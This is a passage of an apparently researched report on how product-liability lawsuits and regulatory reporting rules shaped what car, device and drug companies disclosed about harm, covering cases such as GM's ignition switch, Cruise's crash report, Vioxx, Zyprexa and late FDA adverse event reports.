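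The argument works for a lawyer who knows only the number of claims, but GM's lawyers knew more. Outside lawyers defending individual cases had warned them about punitive damages, and some outside investigators had identified the ignition as the cause. Slavitt answers that every plaintiff can find an expert to blame the product, and that an in-house lawyer who overrules the company's engineers is making the client's decision instead of advising on it. But he concedes that the lawyers could have passed the outside findings to engineers able to judge them, and that junior lawyers seemed reluctant to take worries to their superiors. That concession matters because lawsuits had brought the explanation of the crashes into GM's legal department, and it stayed there while staff used it to price settlements.

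### The duty to report claims

Evidence also existed outside GM's files. Under a law from 2000, the company had been sending the regulator reports of deaths and injuries in these cars for a decade.

Congress passed the TREAD Act (Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act) after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers and other vehicles. The tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall, according to Goldberg and Zipursky. Ford had already replaced tyres in some other countries, and American law had not required it to tell NHTSA. The rules that followed require large manufacturers to send NHTSA quarterly reports that list each claim or notice blaming a vehicle for a death or injury, and give totals for warranty claims, consumer complaints and similar records. Manufacturers must report even claims they think are baseless. An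 executive who misleads the regulator about a defect that kills or seriously injures someone faces up to 15 years in prison.

The system uses liability claims to inform the regulator. When people write to the manufacturer seeking compensation, or sue it, the regulator gets a record of each claim, even if the company settles. But if an injured driver blames herself and never complains, nothing reaches the regulator.

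According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM filed 2,039 such reports on the cars it later recalled over the ignition switch. Between 2004 and 2007 it sent 19 reports of deaths that listed components likely to be related to the switch, and NHTSA asked for the underlying documents on 17 of them. One concerned a 2006 crash in Wisconsin that killed two teenagers. A state trooper had concluded that the Cobalt's ignition had probably slipped out of "run" and linked this to GM's bulletin. NHTSA asked GM about that crash in May 2007, and GM replied in June. Valukas left these reports out of his investigation because nobody had accused GM of breaking the reporting rules.

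The Center for Auto Safety uses the reports to argue that GM's safety staff must have known more than Valukas found. The reports also reflect badly on NHTSA, which had the same documents and decided in 2007 not to open a formal investigation. GM met its duty to report claims without disclosing the defect, because the law left the regulator to connect the claims. GM broke a different rule, which requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of learning that a safety defect exists. A company that avoids the word "defect" can more easily persuade itself that the five-day period has not started.

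Honda did not meet the duty to report claims. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, then the largest civil penalty NHTSA had imposed. Half was for 1,729 claims of death or injury that Honda had failed to report between 2003 and 2014, and half for unreported warranty claims and similar data. Honda had reported 1,144 claims of death or injury in that time, or 40 percent of the total. Eight of the unreported death and injury claims involved Takata airbags that had burst and sprayed metal fragments, a defect that later led to the largest recall in the industry's history.

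Honda blamed errors in data entry and computer coding, and too narrow a reading of what counted as a written claim. Those explanations are plausible. The claimants already knew about their injuries, so under-reporting did not protect Honda from their claims, although it could have delayed a recall and the further claims that a recall attracts. But NHTSA had questioned Honda about discrepancies in 2012, and Honda did not correct them for two years. The penalty for the missing claims came to about $20,000 each, which is small compared with the cost of recalling a popular model. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay another $70 million for similar failures that December. Both companies had under-reported for years, so a lack of reports about a car from this period is poor evidence that the car was safe.

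### Crashes that record themselves

Cars with self-driving or driver-assistance systems automatically store video and sensor data about their own crashes, so a company that wants to hide what happened has to withhold a record that already exists. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report serious crashes involving these systems.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about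 it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, and later a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The injured woman had a strong claim either way, and Cruise settled with her, so leaving out the dragging could do little to reduce what it owed. Cruise had much more to lose from a regulator who could take its cars off the road. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

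The dispute over Tesla's data arose in a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S ran through a junction while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on and its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and maintained that the driver alone was to blame.

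The plaintiffs argued that the car had sent a recording of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla had told them it could not find the recording. A hacker working for the plaintiffs found traces of the upload on the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. Its lawyers said the company had made an honest mistake, while the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. The jury did not explain the punitive award, which could equally reflect how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

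## Did lawsuits make medicines and medical devices safer?

A car maker can change a part without telling anyone, as GM did with its ignition switch, but a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new pacemaker or hip implant in the United States. The FDA publishes data on these applications, so researchers can see how often a company brings out new devices before, during and after a wave of lawsuits. The FDA also collects adverse event reports, in which manufacturers, hospitals and patients describe devices that failed or hurt someone.

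Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) matched these records to court records for 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. It divided the companies' products into 2,089 types, such as pulmonary valves, and looked only at mass litigation, in which federal courts send suits about the same product from many states to a single judge. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, in 37 proceedings covering 215,483 suits. A typical proceeding lasted about seven years.

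### Fewer new devices while the suits ran

When no litigation was under way, companies applied to sell a new device of the types that attracted these suits in 37 percent of years. During litigation, they did so in about 22 percent. Over seven years of litigation, a company would therefore apply in one or two years instead of two or three.

Mass litigation costs money and takes up managers' time, but a shortage of either should also have slowed the company's other work. Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in its other products, even closely related ones, and its patenting didn't fall. Competitors that sold the same type of device but hadn't been sued did slow down, though only by about 6 percentage points.

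The timing suggests that companies were waiting for the suits to end. Applications fell almost as soon as litigation began, stayed low until it ended, and recovered about two years later. If companies had needed the time to design something safer, new devices should have begun to appear after a few years, even during the longest proceedings. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo they worried that plaintiffs would use a redesign as proof that the old device was defective. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives companies limited protection, because it excludes only changes made after a plaintiff's injury, and mass litigation keeps adding patients who were injured after the redesign.

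A series of injuries could explain part of the fall, since it would attract lawyers and might make a company cautious even without lawsuits. Galasso and Luo controlled for the number of adverse event reports and recalls, and found that applications had not been falling before the suits began. But when they compared each device with the same company's most similar products in the same year, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and became less certain.

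### Were the later devices safer?

Delaying new devices harms patients only if those devices are better than the old ones. Galasso and Luo checked this using adverse event reports for each new device. They estimate that devices introduced during litigation had about 60 percent fewer reports than the same company's earlier devices of that type, and about 75 percent fewer reports of death or injury. The share of reports that involved death or injury fell by 21 percentage points. Devices introduced after the litigation had an even better record.

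These figures are a poor measure of safety because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. A device may have few reports because few surgeons chose it. Doctors may also have avoided using devices with a poor reputation on their sickest patients. Galasso and Luo acknowledge both problems.

Lawsuits may also increase reports about the old devices, for example when lawyers' advertisements lead patients to connect an injury with an implant. This would make the new devices look safer by comparison. The estimated fall in reports of death or injury after litigation ended, more than 95 percent, is probably too large for better design alone to explain.

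Patents can be studied without the missing usage figures. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure", and counted about 7 percent as safety-related. While patients were suing a company over a type of device, the company was 3 percentage points more likely to file a safety patent in that field in a given year, and safety patents made up a larger share of its patents. Both measures returned to their old levels once the litigation ended.

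Galasso and Luo suggest that companies may go on using what they invented under pressure, but the companies' patents show no lasting change in what they research. This evidence is still better than Graham's for cars, because it covers the same company's products before, during and after the suits. On this evidence, litigation more likely than not improved some devices but delayed others.

### Reports that only the regulator could see

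From 1999 to 2019, millions of medical device adverse event reports never reached the FDA's public database. In the 1990s the FDA was receiving thousands of device reports a month and had about 15 staff reviewing them, so it let the makers of some devices send a quarterly summary instead of a separate report for each event. The programme, called Alternative Summary Reporting, grew from 12 types of device to 102. It took in 5.8 million reports, while the public database received 8.2 million over the same period.

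The FDA said it had not published the summaries because their format did not fit the public database. Even a former FDA commissioner did not know about the programme when Kaiser Health News exposed it in March 2019. The FDA ended the programme that June.

Lawyers search the public database for clusters of injuries and then look for clients. Federal law generally keeps a manufacturer's mandatory reports out of evidence at trial, but lawyers can still use them to choose which products to investigate. Galasso and Luo compared how public and hidden reports affected the chance that a company was facing mass litigation over a type of device in a given year. That chance averaged 0.4 percent. Each additional 1,000 public reports raised it by about 0.4 percentage points, while additional hidden reports made no difference.

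The difference between the two measures how much a company gains when reports stay out of public view. By a rough calculation, publishing all 5.8 million hidden reports would have added about 23 years of litigation to the roughly 300 in the data, counting each company and type of device separately. The true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The programme covered an unusually large share of high-risk devices, and in 2008 the Supreme Court protected many of those from lawsuits, so some of the hidden reports might not have led to suits even if the FDA had published them.

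The companies may have chosen the programme for convenience rather than privacy. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies used it because filing in bulk saved work. The insiders knew that the reports stayed private, but did not believe that companies commonly used the programme to hide serious incidents. Companies filed fewer hidden reports when more of their incidents involved death or injury. This fits the insiders' account, but the FDA's rules alone could explain it, because they barred companies from reporting deaths and some serious injuries through the programme.

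The programme shows why disclosure to a regulator and disclosure to the public should be considered separately. If a regulator keeps reports private, a company can report problems honestly without attracting lawsuits, so it has one less reason to under-report. But the public then has to rely on the regulator to notice the danger, and the FDA created the programme because its staff could not keep up with the reports.

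### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state lawsuits over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, which applies to the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. Supporters of this rule argue that FDA experts have already weighed the device's benefits for all patients against its dangers, while a jury sees only the patient it hurt. Patients can still sue over devices that went through a lighter review, which only requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

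After the ruling, the chance that a company faced mass litigation over a strictly reviewed device fell by 3 percentage points compared with high-risk devices that had gone through the lighter review. Some suits over strictly reviewed devices continued, but Galasso and Luo found they no longer reduced the number of new products. Galasso and Luo suggest the remaining suits concerned manufacturing mistakes, which give a company less reason to delay a new design.

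Galasso and Luo did not test whether the protected devices became more dangerous, which matters more to patients than the number of new products. In *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, Johnson (2026) argues that Congress and the courts should allow more state suits over devices approved under the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which speeds up review of promising new treatments. Johnson also wants the FDA to supervise these devices more closely.

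Galasso and Luo used the ruling and the hidden reports to check their main result, because both affected the number of lawsuits for reasons that had little to do with a company's plans. In these checks, litigation also reduced new applications. But the estimated fall in the chance of an application was between 109 and 353 percentage points, which is impossible, so the checks can't show how large the effect is.

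### Suppliers who left the implant market

Lawsuits can also drive away companies that had no part in designing a dangerous product. In the 1980s, implant makers bought polymers and silicone from large chemical companies such as DuPont and Dow. The suppliers' usual policy was to sell the materials but warn implant makers that they were responsible for testing.

Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its product, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. Implants brought in only a small part of the suppliers' revenue, so many of them stopped selling to implant makers. This cut off materials for heart valves and other devices not involved in the lawsuits.

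*When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, an earlier study by Galasso and Luo (2019, published in a journal in 2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others after 1990. Patenting by American companies also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which found it easier to buy from suppliers abroad. This suggests the shortage of materials mattered, not just a loss of confidence in implants. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer.

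In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing or producing an implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration of the Act's possible effect, which they did not estimate precisely. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not estimate how many injuries those devices would have caused.

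A supplier can end its liability exposure by leaving the market, without making anything safer or hiding anything. Galasso and Luo think this is most likely when the harm is hard to predict and many of the supplier's customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if patients or users sued. They mention artificial intelligence and robotics as fields where suppliers could leave for the same reason.

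The implant case seems to be an exception. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Michael Moore, who found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. The research could be what raised the insurance costs, since a company that does a lot of it has more untested products to insure. But Galasso and Luo also found in 2017 that medical device patents fell after states reduced doctors' liability. Both studies are evidence against the idea that the threat of lawsuits generally discourages companies from developing new products.

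### Drug companies and doctors

Patients who sue a drug company usually claim that it failed to warn of a side effect, because American courts accept that some medicines are useful but unavoidably dangerous. The company must warn the doctor, not the patient. The doctor is therefore both a possible defendant and the most useful witness, and can escape blame by testifying that the warning was unclear. A patient's lawyers may let the doctor settle for a small sum in return for that testimony, especially if they hope to win punitive damages from the company.

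*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) examined 665 court trials over drugs from 1990 to 2009 and found that a doctor was a co-defendant in 56 percent of them. It then used state caps on punitive damages to test whether doctors pay less because plaintiffs' lawyers go easy on them to win more from the drug company. A cap reduces what the lawyers can win from the company, so they have less reason to go easy on the doctor. A 2018 revision of the paper found that doctors paid 13 to 14 percent more in malpractice cases about medication errors in states with caps. The caps made no difference to payments for other kinds of medical error.

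Shifting liability from doctors to drug companies could change what doctors prescribe. A drug company charges the same price and gives the same warnings in every state, so its price reflects its average liability across the country. Suppose a drug does $10 of harm per prescription and drug companies pay for half of this on average, adding $5 to the price. In a state where the company pays for 80 percent of the harm, doctors expect to pay the other $2. The price increase and the doctor's liability total $7, less than the $10 of harm, so doctors have too little reason to limit their prescriptions. Most American doctors don't buy the drugs they prescribe, so they may ignore the $5, but a fall in their own liability can still affect their choices.

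Insurance claims for 1,227 drugs between 1997 and 2007 fit this prediction. In states that did not cap what doctors could owe for pain and suffering, doctors wrote over 20 percent more prescriptions if drug companies faced uncapped punitive damages. In states with such a cap, uncapped punitive damages had no significant effect on prescriptions, but when Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020) published the study in a journal, they reported a reduction.

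The increase also depended on what the company had already disclosed. For drugs without a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, prescriptions rose by about 25 percent in states where doctors shared the liability. For drugs with one, the estimated rise was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. Helland and colleagues expected this, because a company that has disclosed a danger is already less liable for it, and the doctor has less to gain from blaming the company.

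Helland and colleagues measured prescriptions, but not injuries or whether patients were better off. The additional prescriptions could have harmed people who didn't need the drug, or helped people whose doctors had been too cautious. The study does show that a state can increase a drug company's liability without making anyone more careful.

In one model, a drug company discloses more side effects if its liability rises everywhere, but a change in one small state has almost no effect on its nationwide warnings. Stronger warnings would therefore probably require changes to the law in many states or at the federal level.

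### Childhood vaccines

Congress did change the rules nationally for childhood vaccines. In the early 1980s, many parents sued over the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It contained whole killed whooping cough bacteria and often caused fevers and occasionally seizures. Parents also blamed it for permanent brain damage, particularly after a television documentary in 1982. Later research did not confirm this link, and geneticists found that some of the affected children had a genetic form of epilepsy.

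According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers of the DTP vaccine faced only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar at the start of the 1980s to more than $11 in 1986, mostly to cover the expected cost of lawsuits. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

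Galasso and Luo think vaccine makers probably left the market because they earned too little from vaccines to justify the liability. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, by stopping the disease from spreading, and a company cannot charge for that benefit. A company that must pay for injuries but cannot charge for all the benefits may stop selling a vaccine that saves far more people than it hurts.

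The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. Families had to apply first to a federal compensation programme, paid for by a tax on each dose, where they did not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If a child developed a listed condition within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumed that the vaccine had caused it. The Act limited compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. Families could reject an award and sue, but the Act restricted what they could sue for. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled that they could not claim that a manufacturer should have used a safer design.

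The same Act required more disclosure and better records. Doctors and manufacturers had to report listed injuries to the government, and in 1990 federal agencies set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a public database that also accepts reports from parents. Manufacturers had to keep safety records for every batch, and hiding or destroying those records became a crime. Companies that followed federal rules were protected from punitive damages unless they had intentionally withheld safety information from the regulator. Because the tax paid for most injuries, a manufacturer risked little by reporting an injury and much more by concealing it.

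It is hard to say whether the lawsuits or the Act made the vaccine safer. In 1996 the FDA approved a version for infants made from purified parts of the whooping cough bacterium. It caused fewer fevers and seizures, although its protection wears off sooner. The lawsuits had drawn attention to the old vaccine's side effects, and in the 1986 Act Congress directed the health department to promote safer vaccines. But Japan had switched to a purified vaccine in 1981, fifteen years before the United States, after infants died following vaccination and the government suspended the old one, so the change did not require American-style litigation.

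Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that without lawsuits over design, nobody would make sure that vaccine makers kept up with scientific advances. The majority thought that federal agencies could do this. Some evidence suggests that companies did not lose interest in research. The economist Amy Finkelstein, cited by Galasso and Luo, found that clinical trials of new vaccines increased 2.5-fold after three changes in federal policy, including the 1986 Act. The other two changes increased demand for vaccines directly, so her figure does not measure the effect of liability protection alone. It also covers only new vaccines, whereas Sotomayor was worried about improvements to existing ones.

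## What did drug companies do with evidence of harm?

Lawsuits over several best-selling medicines gave researchers access to the companies' internal files, so they could compare what a company had found with what it told the FDA and doctors. Galasso and Luo counted reports and new products, which cannot show what people inside a company knew.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. In June 2000, it sent the FDA the results of a large trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen, an older painkiller, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it.

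Merck was also testing Vioxx against a placebo to see if it could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from the lawsuits to trace what Merck did with the results. In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on the placebo. In July, Merck gave the FDA a count of 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, and wrote that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

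The statistician had counted deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped taking their pills. The figures for the FDA apparently left out patients who died more than two weeks after stopping. A patient who felt ill, gave up the drug and died a month later would appear only in the first count. By a rough calculation, a harmless drug would produce a gap as large as 29 to 17 about one time in 10, and one as large as 34 to 12 about one time in 500.

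The FDA noticed the extra deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board knew about them and whether it was ethical to continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Merck also said that the trial had no safety board and that the company had not told the ethics committees overseeing the study. Yet Merck's slides for an internal meeting that November combined three Alzheimer's trials and showed that patients on Vioxx were about 2.5 times as likely to die, by either method of counting.

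The remaining trial continued for about two years, and another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on the placebo died in that time. Merck sent the FDA the full counts in 2003, without detailed analysis. In articles published in 2004 and 2005, it reported deaths without testing whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and described Vioxx as "generally well tolerated".

Merck called the criticism false or misleading, and its research head said the FDA had received complete data on deaths, according to American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). He also pointed out that several of the critics had worked for plaintiffs, which was true of Kronmal but not of Psaty. The FDA did eventually receive complete data on deaths, but only after the trial was over, two years after Merck had analysed the counts.

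In a second article in the same journal, Joseph Ross and colleagues used the litigation files to argue that Merck had hidden who wrote its research papers. Company staff or hired writers drafted the papers, and academics who had done little of the work were listed as authors. The published results of one Merck trial left out some of the deaths. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the lead author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had written the first draft and that he had relied on the heart data it gave him.

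Some of the accusations may be wrong. Steven Ferris, whom the article used as an example of a guest author, told American Medical News that he had contributed substantially to the paper. A critic writing in The Rheumatologist searched the same documents for a few of the named authors and found no evidence against some of them. A company's files can show that ghostwriting happened, but an academic's name in them doesn't prove that he did no work.

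Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, not because of lawsuits but after another of its own trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug than among those on a placebo. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 suits, Newser reports. In 2011 it agreed with the Justice Department to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The plea did not cover how Merck had reported the deaths, but the civil part of the settlement did cover false statements about the drug's effect on the heart.

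### Zyprexa and Paxil

The dispute over Eli Lilly's Zyprexa (olanzapine), a treatment for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, was mostly about the size of a risk that Lilly had already disclosed. *Eli Lilly Said to Play Down Risk of Top Pill*, a New York Times article (Berenson, 2006), reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and raised blood sugar, which can both lead to diabetes. The article drew on hundreds of internal documents and emails from 1995 to 2004, which a lawyer for mentally ill patients had supplied.

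In a November 1999 memo based on 70 trials, Lilly wrote that 16 percent of patients on Zyprexa gained more than 66 pounds in a year. Lilly later told doctors about a smaller group of trials, in which 30 percent of patients gained 22 pounds, according to FDAnews' *Dispute Continues Over Eli Lilly's Reporting of Zyprexa Side Effects*. Both figures could be correct, but a doctor who heard only the second would not have expected so many patients to gain more than 66 pounds.

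Fierce Biotech's *Lilly ignored Zyprexa safety data on weight, blood sugar* reports that in Lilly's initial data, patients on Zyprexa were 3.5 times as likely as those on a placebo to have raised blood sugar. But the figures Lilly sent to the FDA for a label change were 3.1 percent on Zyprexa and 2.5 percent on a placebo, a ratio of about 1.2. A company may have good reason to correct its first figures, so the change alone does not prove deception.

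In a letter to doctors, Eli Lilly (2006) objected that the newspaper had relied on selective documents leaked by a consultant to plaintiffs' lawyers. It said Zyprexa's label had listed weight gain and diabetes-related side effects since the drug went on sale. But listing a side effect does not tell doctors how common or severe it is, and Lilly told its salespeople, "Don't introduce the issue!!!"

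That instruction appears in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), a review of eight drugs by two Harvard doctors, Kesselheim and Avorn. They describe a series of lawsuits over Zyprexa in early 2003, followed that September by an FDA order for a more prominent diabetes warning. The suits may have helped bring about the order, but Prescrire's *Olanzapine* traces it to the FDA's own 2002 study. It adds that the new warning prompted 28,000 patients to sue. By early 2007 Lilly's settlements could have come to $1.2 billion, according to Psychiatric News' *Lilly to Pay Out Millions to Settle Lawsuits Over Zyprexa*. In the first large settlement, in 2005, the parties agreed to keep the documents secret, including data on how often the side effects occurred.

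GlaxoSmithKline kept from doctors whole trials of the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) that had found a higher risk of suicidal behaviour in adolescents. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company in June 2004 for not publishing them. GlaxoSmithKline replied that the FDA had not approved Paxil for adolescents and that federal law restricted what it could tell doctors about unapproved uses. Kesselheim and Avorn credit the government's lawsuit and investigations with making GlaxoSmithKline and its competitors release their data, and write that an FDA warning followed. But the warning they cite is from March 2004, so the lawsuit can't have caused it. The case more plausibly changed what companies publish, because it added to the demand for public registers of clinical trials.

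### OxyContin

The case of Purdue Pharma's opioid painkiller OxyContin shows that a penalty can change very little. In 2007, a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and accepted a statement of facts about the drug's early years. Doctors in focus groups in 1995 had said that OxyContin's biggest drawback was its potential for abuse. Sales staff then told doctors that it was less addictive and harder to abuse than other opioids, although a Purdue study had found that a drug user could extract about two thirds of the opioid from a crushed tablet. The FDA-approved label also suggested that the tablet's slow release reduced the risk of abuse, until Purdue removed that claim in 2001.

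Purdue paid about $600 million over the 2007 case. In 2020 it agreed to plead guilty to three more federal charges, PBS reports. One was for a scheme, begun in the year of its first plea, to mislead the Drug Enforcement Administration about the company's efforts to stop suspicious prescribing. Court documents released in December 2019 showed that the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, had withdrawn over $10 billion from the company. Whatever the family's reasons, money that has left a company is harder for injured people to reach, so the threat of damages has less effect on how the company behaves.

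A $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and the Sacklers took effect in May 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *$7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement Now in Effect*, 2026). They must also release more than 30 million documents to a public archive (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars*, 2026). They had resisted releasing the full set (The Week, *Purdue Pharma will release millions of previously hidden documents*). The published account of what Purdue knew has so far depended heavily on the files that prosecutors and plaintiffs selected, and the larger release should let researchers check that selection.

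### Late and incomplete reports

The dates on adverse event reports give some indication of how often companies hold back bad news. A company that learns of a serious side effect not mentioned on its drug's label must report it to the FDA within 15 days. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014. Companies sent about 10 percent of them late (160,383), and 40,500 of the late reports involved deaths, according to BioPharma Dive.

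According to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews 2015), companies were late with about 12 percent of reports that involved a death and 9 percent of the others. Deaths may take longer to investigate, and a Tufts University researcher argued that companies should not put speed before accuracy. But the FDA asks only for the raw information, not a judgment about the cause, and Ma and colleagues saw no practical reason for delays of several months. They also think their figures understate the problem. A company can escape the deadline by classifying an event as less than serious or misstating when it heard about it, and the FDA has reprimanded companies for both.

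Device makers have a similar record. A 2025 BMJ study of 4.4 million adverse event reports from September 2019 to December 2022 found that companies had sent 13.6 percent of them after the 30-day deadline. More than two thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the company learned of the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Many other reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) attributes about half of the late reports to three manufacturers.

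Reports that arrive on time can also leave out information the FDA needs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices found in 2015 that manufacturers often omitted the patient's age or sex, or the date of the event, according to Clifford Law Offices' *Drug Manufacturers Underreporting Medication's Side Effects, Report Finds*. The firm represents injured patients, but its account follows one in the New York Times.

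Some companies' own rules lead them to discard reports of harm. In March 2026 the FDA published a warning letter to Novo Nordisk that cited three deaths among patients taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in the company's drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The FDA did not link the deaths to the drug. Novo Nordisk had cancelled the report of one death because it lacked a patient identifier, although FDA inspectors found the identifier in the company's own records, according to RAPS's *Novo Nordisk gets FDA warning letter for adverse event reporting violations*. The company also let staff cancel a report if the person reporting thought the drug was not to blame, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Novo Nordisk Responds to FDA's Warning Letter Regarding 2025 PADE Inspection* (2026). A badly designed rule could cause such omissions without anyone deciding to hide a death, but a company that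 wanted fewer reports would have little reason to fix it.

### Does the threat of lawsuits change what companies report?

No published study appears to have tested whether a drug company reports side effects more or less fully when its own liability exposure changes. Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, concluded that making companies liable for withholding safety information from the FDA and prescribers tends to discourage them from doing so. Garber inferred this from incentives and case histories and did not measure reporting.

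The nearest test looked at lawyers' advertisements, which describe a drug's side effects and invite viewers to call. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) compared the volume of advertising with 412,901 adverse event reports on 28 groups of drugs over one year. It found no significant relationship, although reports did rise with news coverage, Google searches and FDA safety announcements. This weakens the common defence in court that advertising inflated the number of reports. But lawyers can add reports without advertising. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that reports on Vioxx from lawyers grew substantially between the publication of the naproxen trial and the 2002 label warning, while doctors' reports stayed constant.

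Neither finding measures how companies behave. The Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *PLIVA v. Mensing* may allow a better test. It held that federal law blocks most state suits over the warnings on generic drugs, while patients could still sue the makers of brand-name drugs. If fear of lawsuits delays reports, generic manufacturers should have filed on time more often after 2011, compared with brand-name manufacturers. If the threat of lawsuits keeps companies honest, they should have filed on time less often. The reports that Ma and colleagues studied cover the years before and after the ruling.

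### Lawsuits, sales or the regulator

Without such a test, the best evidence of motive is what companies wrote at the time, and Lilly's documents mostly suggest that it was protecting sales. Berenson reports that Lilly feared being more open about Zyprexa's risks would reduce sales. PR Watch's *Lilly's Art of Ignoring Drug's Diabetes Risk* quotes a sales document in which the company called neutralising customers' concerns "essential to the future growth of Zyprexa". The amounts of money involved fit that motive, since Zyprexa earned more than $4 billion in 2005, almost a third of Lilly's revenue, and the $1.2 billion in settlements was worth less than four months of those sales.

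Merck's payments were much larger, since $4.85 billion was roughly two years of Vioxx sales. But if Merck had accurately forecast those lawsuits, it would have had a reason to warn doctors in 2001, because every new patient who took the drug without a warning was a possible plaintiff. If Merck's managers were thinking about lawsuits at all, they must have badly underestimated them, or hoped that nobody would connect a common event like a heart attack with a painkiller. According to BioPharm International, the Justice Department's settlement with Merck covered misleading statements it made to increase sales.

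Merck's statistician set out the deaths in a memo and Lilly's staff analysed 70 trials, so the risk that lawyers would read these files did not stop either company from investigating. If legal discovery had been the main fear, employees should have avoided writing things down, as some did at GM. The risk could still have affected companies that wrote nothing, because they would have left no documents to find.

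Fear of the regulator is harder to separate from fear of lost sales, because the FDA decides what a company can sell and what the label must say. The clearest evidence that a company feared the regulator comes from Bayer, which withdrew the cholesterol drug Baycol (cerivastatin) after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. By 1999 Bayer had received reports suggesting that Baycol was ten times as likely as similar drugs to cause a severe muscle disorder, but the company did not process all of them. A Bayer official wrote that the company had to hand over bad news if the FDA asked, "but if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". The official was worried about the FDA, but having no bad news on file also makes a company harder to sue.

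The FDA's penalties for late reports are a weaker threat. The agency can fine a company or, in extreme cases, restrict or withdraw a drug, but it rarely does, according to the Star Tribune. A company may therefore risk more by reporting a death on time, which could lead to a stronger warning, than by reporting it late.

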